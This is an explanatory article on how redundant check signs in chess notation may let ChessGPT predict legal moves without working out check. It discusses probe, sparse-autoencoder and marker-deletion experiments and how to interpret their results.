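# Notation shortcuts: how redundant marks in training data let language models predict correctly without using the underlying rule

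## What is a notation shortcut, and what does chess notation give away?

The text that language models learn from often states things an attentive reader could work out. In written chess games, for example, a plus sign usually follows a move that attacks the enemy king, although anyone who has followed the game can see the attack from the positions of the pieces. A model trained on millions of these games may learn to track the pieces and detect the attack, or it may learn to look for the plus sign. Both methods predict well as long as the plus signs are there, so the model's score does not show which one it uses.

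A *marker* is a symbol in the data that records a fact the rest of the text already determines. It is *redundant* when the preceding text and the rules leave only one possibility for it, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from it. The *underlying rule* is the computation that yields the fact without the marker. For the plus sign, that means working out from the positions of the pieces whether any of them attacks the king. A model takes a *notation shortcut* when it uses the marker instead of the underlying rule.

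The term "notation shortcut" comes from Yusuf's *Checking out models*, a write-up of a student project at a research bootcamp in Oxford. The project studied ChessGPT, a small language model that Adam Karvonen trained on about 16 million chess games. When the plus signs that mark check were removed, the model's share of legal moves in check positions fell from over 99% to under 58%.

### How players write down a game

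Chess programs commonly store games in a plain-text format called Portable Game Notation (PGN). *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994), written by readers of the internet newsgroup rec.games.chess, sets out the format. Each square's name is a letter, a to h from White's left, followed by a digit, 1 to 8 from White's side of the board. A move consists of the piece's English initial and the square where it lands, except that the knight takes N because the king already has K, and pawns get no letter. So "Nf3" puts a knight on f3 and "e4" puts a pawn on e4.

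PGN then adds markers to the move. An "x" goes just before the landing square when the move captures something. A "+" goes at the end of a move that gives check, and a "#" replaces the "+" when the check is checkmate, which ends the game.

Annotators also write "!" after moves they consider good and "?" after moves they consider bad. The specification treats check signs separately because they convey nothing subjective. If two knights could reach the same square, the writer must add a letter or digit to tell them apart, even if only one of the moves would give check. Deleting a "+" therefore never leaves any doubt about which move a player made. The specification also suggests that programs reading untidy files add missing check signs themselves, which is possible only because the moves alone determine which ones give check.

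The international chess federation, FIDE, makes the signs for capture, check and checkmate optional for players keeping score by hand. Its *Appendix C. Algebraic Notation* prints one sample game three times, in different styles. White's eighth move is "Qe3+" in the first version and "Qe3" in the second, which also omits the capture signs.

Unlike the check sign, the capture sign gives the reader new information when it appears, because it comes before the landing square. A reader who has got as far as "Nx" learns that the knight is about to take an enemy piece, and the "x" becomes redundant only when the landing square follows. The check sign, "+", comes last, after everything that determines it.

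Some notations have no such markers. Chess engines and the programs that display their games exchange moves in UCI (Universal Chess Interface) notation, which gives the starting square, the landing square and almost nothing else. The protocol text, *UCI (=universal chess interface)*, includes the examples "e2e4" for a pawn move, "e1g1" for White's kingside castling and "e7e8q" for a pawn that reaches the far end and becomes a queen. The "q" isn't redundant, because the player could have chosen another piece. The notation doesn't mark checks or captures.

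### One position, with and without the plus sign

Consider a game that has reached White's third move:

1.e4 e5 2.f4 Qh4+ 3.

White has moved two pawns, from e2 to e4 and from f2 to f4. Black has moved a pawn from e7 to e5 and then the queen from d8 to h4. White's king is still on its starting square, e1. The queen attacks along the diagonal from h4 through g3 and f2 to e1. White's second move took the pawn off f2, so nothing blocks the diagonal and the king is in check.

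Under the FIDE Laws of Chess (2022), a king is in check when at least one enemy piece attacks it, and no player may make a move that leaves their own king in check. A player in check must therefore capture the attacking piece, move the king to a square that no enemy piece attacks, or block the attack with another piece. Blocking works only against a queen, rook or bishop that is not next to the king. If none of these is possible, it is checkmate.

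Now count White's options, at first looking only at how the pieces move and ignoring the danger to the king. The pawns have 13 moves, the knights 5, the bishops 5, the queen 4 and the king 2, while the rooks are shut in. That makes 29. Then apply the rule about check:

- No white piece can reach h4, so White cannot capture the queen.
- A block has to land on g3 or f2. The only piece other than the king that can get to either square is the pawn on g2, which can step to g3.
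- The king can go to e2 or f2, but f2 lies on the queen's diagonal. Only e2 is safe.

White has two legal moves, g3 and Ke2. The other 27 are illegal, including the natural-looking Nf3, which develops a knight and attacks the queen. A player who knew how the pieces move but overlooked the check, and picked one of the 29 moves at random, would break the rules about 93% of the time. If Black's queen had stopped two squares earlier, on f6, all 30 of White's moves would have been legal.

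Deleting the plus sign changes none of this, and neither does a switch to UCI notation.

| Notation | Text before White's third move | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| PGN | 1.e4 e5 2.f4 Qh4+ 3. | g3, Ke2 |
| PGN without the check marker | 1.e4 e5 2.f4 Qh4 3. | g3, Ke2 |
| UCI | e2e4 e7e5 f2f4 d8h4 | g2g3, e1e2 |

The plus sign does save the reader work, because "Qh4" alone doesn't show whether the move gives check. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nc3 Qh4, the queen is on the same square, but the pawn on f2 still shields the king, so PGN adds no plus sign. Without the marker, a reader has to know what happened to that pawn. Here that means looking back one move, but in a long game it may mean looking back thirty. The check may also come from a piece that hasn't moved for just as long, when another piece moves out of its way.

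Information theory gives "redundant" an exact meaning. Let *g* be the text of a game up to the end of a move but before any check sign, and let *m* be what comes next: "+", "#" or neither. The conditional entropy of the marker given the game is

H(M | G) = −Σ p(g) Σ p(m | g) log p(m | g),

where the outer sum runs over games and the inner sum over the possible markers. It measures how uncertain the marker remains, on average, to someone who knows the game so far. In correctly written PGN the rules make the marker a function of the game, m = f(g). So p(m | g) is 1 for one value of *m* and 0 for the rest, every term vanishes (by convention 0 log 0 counts as 0), and H(M | G) = 0. The marker carries zero bits. It follows that someone who knows *g* and the rules can predict White's reply exactly as well without *m* as with it.

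Entropy doesn't account for how hard *f* is to compute. The zero applies to a reasoner that can compute *f* without effort, but a network that has not learned *f*, or computes it unreliably, predicts better when the plus sign is in its input.

### How a language model reads a game

A language model such as ChessGPT trains by *next-token prediction*. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (unit of text) that could come next, and training then adjusts its internal weights to make the token that did come next more probable. ChessGPT's tokens are single characters. After "1.e4 e5 2.f4 Qh4" it has to predict the "+", and a few characters later it has to predict White's move.

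During training, the model's input is always the true text up to the point of prediction, whatever the model predicted earlier. This is called *teacher forcing*. Suppose the model gives the "+" after "Qh4" a probability of only 1%. The training loss penalizes this, but the correct "+" is still in the model's input when it predicts White's third move.

*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further, usually on a smaller and more specific set of texts. For chess, that could be a set of games written without plus signs.

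Researchers can test what a model has learned by examining its predictions. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained models on games in UCI notation, then gave them the start of a game and the starting square of the next move, and checked which destination square they predicted. In one example, White has a bishop on f1 with five legal destinations. If the model predicts "g1", it has probably lost track of which piece is on f1, since bishops can't move sideways. If it predicts "g2", it has probably missed the pawn already there. A model's *legal-move accuracy* is the share of test positions in which it predicts a legal move. This measure is more forgiving than requiring the move the player actually chose, and better for testing whether a model follows the rules.

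Other methods examine the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on its way to a prediction. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some fact from these activations, such as which piece stands on e1. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the fact, though the model may not use it. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is an *SAE feature*, and researchers usually give it a label, such as "White is in check", based on the inputs that make it active.

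### Why more games of the same kind cannot expose the shortcut

The wider problem is older than computers. In the early 1900s, Clever Hans, a horse owned by the German schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. Questioners unknowingly tensed up as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and the horse stopped on that cue. The cue failed only when Pfungst hid the questioner or used one who didn't know the answer, and nobody had a reason to do either in von Osten's ordinary demonstrations.

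In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) counted the Clever Hans effect among the forerunners of what they called shortcut learning. They defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules classify these pictures perfectly, using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. The network used position, and its accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. Testing it on new pictures with the original arrangement could not have revealed this, because all three rules give the same answers there.

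The check marker allows the same kind of shortcut, but this one is harder to detect. Stars can appear anywhere in a picture, so a rule based on position will eventually fail on a star in the wrong corner. Correctly written PGN marks every check, so collecting more games will never produce an unmarked check that exposes the shortcut.

This also sets the marker apart from an ordinary spurious correlation. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, defines spurious correlations as involving features that go along with the right answer but have no meaning of their own, such as the colour of the sky in a legendary set of tank photographs. The plus sign does have a meaning, and it correctly marks a check. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a more formal account, in which a spurious attribute appears with more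 than one label. Grass appears behind most cows but also behind some sheep, so a model that uses grass to identify cows gets those sheep wrong. Researchers can detect this reliance on grass from such exceptions, by sorting the data into groups by label and attribute and looking at the group with the worst error.

Chess moves can be divided into four groups: check with a plus sign, no check and no plus sign, check without a plus sign, and a plus sign without check. PGN contains only the first two. Worst-group error is therefore measured only on moves where the plus sign correctly indicates whether there is check, so a model that uses only the plus sign passes.

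The plus sign that marks check in chess notation is never wrong, yet it counts as irrelevant under a causal test from *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* Joshi, Pan and He (2022) classify features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the label, and the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. A film director's name in a review scores low on both, and they call such features irrelevant. The word "not" is often necessary to a sentence's meaning but seldom sufficient to determine it. When the label is whether a king is in check, the plus sign scores zero on both, because erasing it leaves the king in check and adding it to a move that doesn't give check has no effect on the position.

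The usual fix for an irrelevant feature is to balance the data by giving counterexamples more weight, but this doesn't work for the check marker because it has no counterexamples. Joshi and colleagues planted an irrelevant feature in their data by adding "!!" to pairs of sentences so that 90% of the pairs containing it had the same label. A researcher can balance that data by giving more weight to the other 10%.

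Someone has to write examples in which the plus sign and the check don't match, either by adding plus signs where there is no check or by *marker deletion*, which removes the marker from the input at test time and leaves the moves unchanged. Deleting the plus sign after "Qh4", for example, gives "1.e4 e5 2.f4 Qh4 3." The game is legal, but every check in ChessGPT's training data had a plus sign, so the string is *off-distribution*, meaning that text like it never or almost never occurs in training. A model may predict badly on such text because it cannot work out the check, or only because the text is unfamiliar.

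## What happened when the check marker was removed from a chess model's input?

Two student projects deleted the plus sign from ChessGPT's input, and in both, about 40% of the model's moves in check positions became illegal. Most earlier evidence suggested that the model followed the rules by tracking the pieces.

### Why ChessGPT seemed to have learned the rules

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two models on the same games. Both deletion tests used the smaller one, which has 8 layers and 25 million parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than commercial language models have. Its vocabulary is the 32 characters that appear in PGN games, and it can read up to 1,023 characters at once, enough for about 92 moves by each side. The training data was 16 million games that people had played on the website Lichess.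 Karvonen started from random weights and gave the model no information about the rules.

After training, 99.6% of the model's moves were legal. It scored 46% (counting a draw as half a win) against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, which plays at roughly 1300 on chess's Elo rating scale. Karvonen checked a random sample of 100 games and found that by the tenth turn none matched anything in the training data, so memorized games don't explain these results.

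The model may instead keep track of the board, which Karvonen tested with linear probes. For each of the 64 squares, a probe classified the square as empty or as holding one of the twelve kinds of piece. It read the model's activations at the full stop after each move number, just before White moves. Karvonen used only one player's turns because the model represented pieces as "mine" and "yours" rather than as white and black. A probe for white and black pieces, trained on both players' turns together, got only 86% of squares right.

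In January 2024, Karvonen's *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* reported the first results. The probe for the 8-layer model classified 98.0% of squares correctly, which means it got more than one of the 64 squares wrong in an average position. A rerun for the later paper gave 99.1%. Some of this accuracy does not depend on training, because many squares are empty or still hold the piece that started there. Probes on a network with random weights got 70.8% in the first test and 75.0% in the second. Training still made a large difference, even though PGN never lists where the pieces stand.

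To test whether the model uses the information the probes found, Karvonen edited its activations. Each edit subtracted the probe's direction for a piece the model was about to move, on that piece's square, and left the game text unchanged. If the model relied on this information, its next moves should have been legal on a board without the piece. Across 5,000 positions, the 8-layer model's moves were legal on the altered board 41.0% of the time without the edit and 90.4% with it.

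It is easy to conclude from this that the model has learned the rules. Karvonen had already done so in the January post, writing that the larger, 50-million-parameter model "learns a diverse set of rules, including check, checkmate, castling" and others. In a later post, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, Karvonen cited the probes, the edits and the legal-move rate as evidence that ChessGPT tracks the board. There are more possible games of chess than atoms in the universe, so it's plausible that only a model that tracks the board could play legally so often. Karvonen added that there were no strong guarantees.

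The probe results are good evidence that the model represents where the pieces are. They are weaker evidence that it works out check from those positions, because the input in all these tests was ordinary PGN, which puts a plus sign after every check. The probes tested whether the activations contained the positions of the pieces, but didn't test whether the model used those positions to find attacks on the king.

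### The perfect score for check

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, did look for check inside the model. They trained hundreds of sparse autoencoders on the activations after the sixth layer. They also wrote code that determines facts about a position, such as whether the player to move is in check. Then they measured how well each SAE feature picked out the positions where a given fact held, counting a feature as "on" when its activation passed a set fraction of its maximum. The score was

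F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Here *P*, the precision, is how often the fact is true in positions where the feature is on. *R*, the recall, is how often the feature is on in positions where the fact is true. F1 reaches 1 only if the feature is on in every position where the fact is true and in no others.

| Fact about the position | Linear probe | Best single SAE feature | Linear probe, untrained network |
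|---|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The player to move may still castle | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| The player to move could give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| The player to move attacks two major pieces at once (a fork) | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| A piece cannot move without exposing its king (a pin) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Check was the only one of 15 properties to score 1.00 with both the probe and the best single feature.

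The plus sign that marks check in PGN could account for the score of 1.00. Karvonen and colleagues read the activations only at the token just before White's move. In "2.f4 Qh4+ 3." that token is the final full stop, three characters after the plus sign. A feature that only detected a recent plus sign would score 1.00, and so would one that worked out the check from the positions of the pieces. The scores for forks and pins, which PGN doesn't mark, are much lower, but forks and pins are also harder to work out, so the comparison is only suggestive.

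The untrained network's score of zero shows that training produced the check features, but those features could just as well be detecting the plus sign that marks check. Karvonen and colleagues warned that patterns in the notation can inflate these scores, but their example was castling, which has its own distinctive notation, rather than check.

### Turning the check features up

Jon Kutasov and David Steinberg studied these features in a final project for ARENA, a training programme in AI safety research. In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, they describe the work as "5 days of hacking" and warn that there may be bugs. They used one autoencoder with 4,096 features and focused on 30 that the earlier metrics had identified as perfect classifiers of "the player to move is in check".

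In a reply to a comment on the post, Kutasov and Steinberg explain that many of the "perfect" features are on only when there is a check but stay off during many other checks, so they have high precision without high recall. Many seem to specialize. Feature 3911 responds to checks from a knight, feature 3168 to a rook or queen attacking from the side, and feature 2794 mostly to a bishop or queen attacking from the top left. A plus sign doesn't show which piece is giving check or from which direction, so these features must also depend on the moves or on where the pieces are.

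Next they tested whether the features affect the model's moves. They encoded the activations with the autoencoder, set each of the 30 features to 30% of its maximum value, and decoded the result back into the model, with a correction for the autoencoder's own errors. Then they looked at the model's *logit*, or raw score, for "K" as the next character. They chose "K" because it begins every king move except castling, and players move their kings much more often when in check.

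In positions without check, the logit for "K" rose from about zero to by far the highest. In check positions, it was already fairly high and rose further. So the features, at least as a group, influence which piece the model moves.

The test is imprecise, though, because the same edit also raised the logits of characters that can't legally follow the full stop. Kutasov and Steinberg suspect that many of the 30 features affect predictions at other points in the notation and have no effect on White's move. A higher logit for "K" also doesn't guarantee a legal reply to check, since the king may move to another attacked square.

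### Taking the plus sign away

Before deleting any plus signs, Kutasov and Steinberg checked whether the model could predict them. They cut game texts off just before a "+", and the model predicted "+" as the next character about 97% of the time. Nothing in the text had yet marked the check, so the model had to get it from the moves. But they used only texts where a plus sign came next, so the test didn't measure how often the model would also predict one after a move that doesn't give check.

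The researchers removed the check marker from the input, changing texts like "Nd4+ 26." to "Nd4 26.", and had the model predict White's move. The 30 check features almost never activated, and the share of predicted moves that were legal fell from about 100% to about 60%.

Kutasov and Steinberg were surprised that it didn't drop further. The features were off, and they had found that turning them down makes a king move much less likely. If those features held the model's only information about the check, it should have moved like a player who hadn't noticed the check. Such a player, choosing at random, would usually break the rules, as in the queen check on h4. Kutasov and Steinberg concluded that the model retains some information about check outside these features, but did not identify where.

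Their reasoning is plausible, but random choice is a weak baseline. ChessGPT predicts moves that people tend to play, and some of those get out of check by accident. If a bishop gives check from an undefended square, capturing it is a natural move even for a player who has missed the check. Kutasov and Steinberg didn't calculate how often ordinary good moves would happen to be legal in their positions, so it's hard to know how much of the 60% is luck.

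Mani, Prince, Sassan and Yusuf, a team at the Oxford bootcamp, repeated the deletion test to get a baseline for their fine-tuning experiments. Yusuf reports that the original model's legal-move accuracy in check positions was 99.3% with the plus sign and 57.6% without it, which is close to the earlier result. Both teams tested the same model, so the agreement makes a bug less likely but doesn't show that other chess models behave the same way.

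The Oxford team also found that the model predicted the same move with and without the plus sign in only 43.2% of positions. In at least 41.7% of positions, the move changed from legal to illegal, which accounts for most of the differences. But if the accuracy and agreement figures come from the same positions, about a quarter of the legal moves the model made without the sign also differed from the ones it made with it.

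Yusuf doesn't specify whether the model always gave its most probable move or drew one at random according to its probabilities. If it drew at random, some moves would have differed even on identical text.

Deleting the capture marker "x" lowered the original model's share of legal moves from 99.1% to 89.6%, a drop of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 41.7 for the plus sign. This doesn't mean the model depends on "x" about a quarter as much, because the two errors have different consequences. Missing a check makes most of the model's candidate moves illegal, whereas missing a capture makes it wrong about what stands on a single square, so most of its moves are still legal.

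Deleting the "x" from the pawn capture "exd5" leaves "ed5", a form that doesn't occur in correct PGN, whereas deleting the plus sign from "Qh4+" leaves "Qh4", an ordinary move. Some of the errors may come from the unfamiliar spelling of pawn captures. Yusuf calls the capture results preliminary and suggests looking at pawn captures separately.

### Predicting the checkmate sign

Checkmate needed a different test because it ends the game and leaves no reply to judge. The Oxford team took 1,000 checkmate positions, removed the "#" from the end of the mating move, and had the model predict it. The model got 79.6% right when the text kept the plus signs and 72.9% when the team removed those as well.

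A mating move is marked "#" rather than "+", so those plus signs must have marked checks earlier in the game. Although they are redundant, deleting them lowered the model's score by 6.7 percentage points.

When the model was wrong, it predicted "+" 99.5% of the time. It therefore marked more than 99% of the mating moves as giving check, if either "+" or "#" counts as correct. It had difficulty telling checkmate from ordinary check, which takes much more work than finding an attack on the king because it requires ruling out every possible reply. Yusuf concludes that the model has partly learned to detect an attack on the king and struggles with the rest.

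The frequency of the two signs may also matter. A game can contain many "+" signs but at most one "#", so a model that can't tell which is right will usually do better by predicting "+". The team tested only checkmates, so its figures don't show how often the model would wrongly put "#" after an ordinary check. This test measures how often the model writes "#" after a mating move. Whether the model can use a check to choose a legal reply is measured by the deletion test instead.

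### Missing details

Neither team gives the number of check positions it tested or any error bars. For a percentage *p* measured on *n* independent positions, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 57.6%, that is roughly ±10 percentage points with 100 positions and ±3 with 1,000. A fall of about 40 points would stand out even with 100 positions. The drop for the capture marker would be much less certain on a sample that small, and the difference between 57.6% and 60% may well be due to chance. Yusuf doesn't link to any code, but Kutasov and Steinberg do, so other people can rerun their tests on a larger sample.

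The Oxford write-up also has no date. It comes from the organizers' third bootcamp. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* lists the previous one as scheduled for 30 June to 11 July 2025, and OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026) reports three completed rounds, so the project dates from between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The ARENA project is older, since a November 2024 report on that programme already cites it.

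It's also unclear how much text the Oxford team changed in its deletion test. For the fine-tuning data, the team removed every plus sign from every game. If it did the same in the test, the model's input was a whole game in unfamiliar notation, while Kutasov and Steinberg's example is missing only one character, just before the move in question.

Both student teams attribute the illegal moves to the missed check. That is the most likely explanation for most of them, but neither team reports how many would have been legal if the king had not been in check. Karvonen's own code for testing ChessGPT, *chess_llm_interpretability*, counts a move as legal if a standard chess library can read it as a move on the current board, and counts everything else as illegal. If the student teams scored moves in a similar way, the illegal 40% could include moves by pieces that aren't there, or strings that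 aren't moves at all, along with moves that leave the king in check.

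## Had the model learned what check is?

At least three things could explain why ChessGPT made illegal moves without the plus sign, and each would imply something different about what the model had learned.

Yusuf reads the results as showing that ChessGPT never learned to detect check, writing that the model "genuinely does not know it is in check" without the plus sign. Every check that ChessGPT had to answer in training came with that sign, so it could learn to respond without detecting an attack on the king. On this reading, the legal moves it still makes when the sign is deleted are luck, and it can predict many plus signs only from rough cues, such as a queen landing near the enemy king.

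The model has to predict the plus sign at the end of Black's move, so it works out there whether the move gives check. Teacher forcing then puts the correct sign into its input. When the model predicts White's move a few characters later, it uses only the sign and doesn't work out the attack again.

*The model detects check but follows the notation when the check sign is missing.* Just before White's move, the model has evidence about check from both the pieces and the notation. The two always agree in ordinary PGN, but they conflict once the sign is deleted, and the model then often follows the notation. This would explain why Kutasov and Steinberg found more legal moves than they expected.

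| Measurement | Never learned check | Detects it once, then reads only the sign | Detects it, but the missing sign overrules it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus signs the model writes after moves that don't give check | Many | Few | Few |
| Legal replies to check without the sign | As many as luck allows | As many as luck allows | More than luck allows |
| Check readable from the activations before the reply, without the sign | No | No | Yes |
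| Moves that expose the model's own king when it isn't in check | Common | Probably rare | Probably rare |

The student teams measured legal replies but gave no chance baseline. Kutasov and Steinberg also found that 30 check features stopped activating when the check sign was removed. This is only weak evidence against the overruling explanation, because those features may have depended on the sign from the start. Other features that track the pieces could have stayed active, and nobody has trained a new probe on games without the signs to find out.

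### Predicting the sign takes some knowledge of check

ChessGPT has to predict the plus sign before it can read it one character later. A model that could only read the sign would do badly at predicting it.

Black's "Qh4" gives check after 1.e4 e5 2.f4 but not after 1.e4 e5 2.Nc3, so a model that writes the "+" only in the first game must be using something earlier in the text. In a common opening, it could have memorized the sequence. To place the "+" correctly in the middle of a new game, it needs some way of computing whether the move attacks the king, even if that method doesn't always work.

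ChessGPT's 97% score at predicting the sign does not measure false alarms, since a program that wrote "+" after every move would have scored 100% on the same test.

How much this matters depends on how common checks are. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models on games from Lichess, which also supplied ChessGPT's games. The player to move was in check about 7% of the time. At that rate, a model that marked 97% of checks but also 5% of other moves would write about two wrong plus signs for every three right ones.

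ChessGPT's false alarms are probably not much more common than that. Training penalizes a model for giving high probability to the wrong character, so a well-trained model should rank "+" above a space only when a check is more likely than not. If ChessGPT's probabilities are roughly accurate, at least half of its plus signs are right, and it wrongly marks at most about 7% of the moves that don't give check. These figures are inferred from how training works, not measured. Still, a model that marks nearly all checks with so few false alarms has learned a good deal about which moves attack a king. This is the main reason to think ChessGPT may have learned to detect check.

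A transformer could detect a check and then lose track of it three characters later, because each layer can use only what *earlier* layers computed for previous characters. The model can use the last layer's result at the "4" of "Qh4" to predict the next character, but not any later ones. Karvonen found that the 8-layer model has an accurate picture of the board by layer 5. If it needs most of the remaining layers to find attacks on the king, it may detect the check in time to predict the plus sign but too late to use that result in predicting White's move. Nobody has tested which layer of ChessGPT detects check.

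### A missing plus sign is evidence of no check

Every check in the training data has a sign, so a move without one is never a check. Deleting the sign from a checking move therefore removes a cue and also falsely indicates that the move is not a check.

Bayes' rule shows how strong that information is. After reading a move with no sign, the odds of check are

P(check | moves) / P(no check | moves) × P(no sign | check) / P(no sign | no check).

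The first fraction is the odds of check based on the moves alone. The second is the factor by which the missing sign should change those odds. In ChessGPT's training data, P(no sign | check) is 0 and P(no sign | no check) is 1, so the second fraction is zero. This makes the odds of check zero unless the moves had already made check certain. In that case the rule gives no answer, because such a text should never occur.

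A trained network is unlikely to be that certain of anything. Suppose it assigns a 97% probability to check based on the moves, which gives odds of about 32 to 1. Suppose it also assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a check lacking its sign, which is reasonable because 16 million games contain tens of millions of checks. If the sign is missing, the odds of check fall to about 1 to 31,000. A model that made the best possible use of its training data, but was slightly uncertain where the pieces were, would therefore assign almost no probability to check.

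A model that relies on the notation could choose an illegal move even if it can detect check. In correct PGN, "Qh4" followed by a space instead of a plus sign means that the queen isn't giving check, so something must be blocking the diagonal. Nf3 would be a fine move if that were true. The illegal moves after the plus sign is deleted could therefore come from a model that detects check quite well but gives too much weight to the notation, or from one that can't detect check at all.

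Masking the check sign would be a fairer test, because it would hide the sign without implying that there is no check. But ChessGPT's vocabulary has no mask character.

### The same problem in other deletion tests

Researchers often remove part of an input to find out whether a model uses it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that this test can be very misleading. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with an average colour, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures with the same share of pixels replaced got 63.5% right. Most of the useful information was still there, so the original network must have failed mainly because it had never seen pictures like these.

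Hooker and colleagues recommend removing the feature and training a new model without it. This helps distinguish a drop in accuracy caused by lost information from one caused by unfamiliar input, but it wouldn't show how much the original ChessGPT depended on the plus sign. The sign is redundant, so a network trained without it could in principle play just as well, even if the original relied on it heavily. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when information is redundant, their test may show no drop in accuracy until every copy is removed. The retrained network may also learn something the original never did.

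Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that when changing the input to one particular trained model changes its prediction, there's no doubt about the cause. In that sense, the deletion tests show conclusively that ChessGPT as it stands needs the plus sign to play legally in many check positions.

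Their own worry is that the result may depend partly on chance. Training doesn't teach a model how to handle inputs it never sees, so its response to them depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights. They give the example of a model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative, which then gets a blank token instead of a word. It still produces an answer, though it has learned nothing about the blank. Similarly, a second ChessGPT trained on the same games from different starting weights might play equally well on ordinary PGN but make far more or far fewer legal moves without the plus signs. Only one trained model was tested, so we can't tell how much of the 57.6% is particular to it.

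Hase and colleagues suggest including altered inputs in training, which lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average in their experiments. Training ChessGPT on games with missing check signs would make such games familiar to it, but could also teach it to detect check. Testing the retrained model therefore wouldn't show whether the original had learned to detect check.

One could object that a model that really followed the board would detect the contradiction. Some evidence suggests that models like ChessGPT can detect when something is wrong. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) studied OthelloGPT, a network of about the same size trained on 20 million random games of the board game Othello, and measured how far its activations shifted from one move to the next. With no labelled examples, this measure ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the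 time, where chance is 50%. A sparse autoencoder raised this to about 75%, and linear probes trained on labelled moves also separated legal from illegal ones.

But "Qh4" is a legal move, and the text's only error is the missing plus sign. Even if ChessGPT's activations do reflect the conflict, that doesn't settle whether the model should rely on its representation of the board or on the notation. A chess player who sees "Qh4" without its plus sign will assume the writer left it out, because people often do. Nothing in ChessGPT's training data suggests that this can happen. So the reply works against a model with no uncertainty about the board, and there's little reason to think ChessGPT is such a model.

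### What should 57.6% be compared with?

Neither student team worked out how often a player who ignored every check would move legally by chance, so it's hard to judge whether 57.6% is impressive.

Let *c* be the share of check positions in which such a player happens to move legally, and let *k* be the share in which the model detects the check and answers it correctly. If the model has ordinary luck in the rest, its legal-move accuracy is k + (1 − k)c. Setting this equal to 0.576 gives

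k = (0.576 − c) / (1 − c).

The same test result could mean that, without the sign, ChessGPT detects more than half of all checks or none of them, depending on how often luck produces a legal move. If luck produces one 7% of the time, as it does for a random choice in the h4 example, the model detects and answers 54% of checks. That share falls to 39% if luck produces a legal move 30% of the time, to 15% at 50%, and to zero at 57.6%.

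The best available estimate of *c* comes from Marosi and Antal, who trained chess models without directly training them to predict replies to check. For some models, they kept these replies in the input games but excluded them from the training loss. The final version of one such model, with 64 million parameters, put 44% of its probability on legal replies and 48% on moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check. They trained other models only on games without checks. At the first check of a new game, these models put 45% to 52% of their probability on legal replies, compared with 85% to 91% for normally trained models.

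A chess model with no training in how to answer check still answers it correctly about half the time. ChessGPT's 57.6% isn't much higher, and much of what surprised Kutasov and Steinberg may need no special explanation.

The comparison is rough, though, because Marosi and Antal measured how models spread their probability over all moves, while the student teams counted predicted moves, and the positions differed. The models trained without check also may not have been relying on luck alone. Marosi and Antal found pairs of positions in which a piece has the same two candidate moves, but each move is legal in only one of the positions. A model that ignored the board would always prefer the same move, so it could never be right on both. The models that had never seen a check were right on both in 65% to 78% of pairs, compared with 93% to 97% for normally trained models. Because they had learned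 something about attacks on the king from the rest of the game, the value of *c* for a player who knows nothing about check is probably below one half.

These experiments also show that a network can learn check without the plus sign. The models read and write each move as a single token from a vocabulary of 1,970. The possible combinations of starting square, landing square and promotion piece take up 1,968 of these, which leaves too few tokens for check signs. The normally trained models must have worked out the checks from the moves. The smallest of them had fewer than half as many parameters as ChessGPT.

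Answering check may also involve more than one skill. Marosi and Antal took a model that had never seen a check and trained it on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which can't be blocked. Its probability of making a legal reply rose from 57% to 90% for other knight checks, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. A model may therefore answer some kinds of check well and others badly, which a single accuracy figure won't show.

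### Attacks that PGN doesn't mark

PGN has no marker for two rules closely related to check. A pinned piece may not move if that would expose its king, and the king may not step onto an attacked square. Both rules require working out whether the king would be under attack.

In the opening 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, White's bishop attacks the knight on c6, but Black's pawn on d7 shields the king, so the knight can move freely. If the game continues 3...d6 4.d4, the pawn has left d7 and only the knight stands between the bishop and the king on e8. Capturing the pawn on d4 with the knight is now illegal, though it looks natural. The text contains no mark showing that the knight has become pinned.

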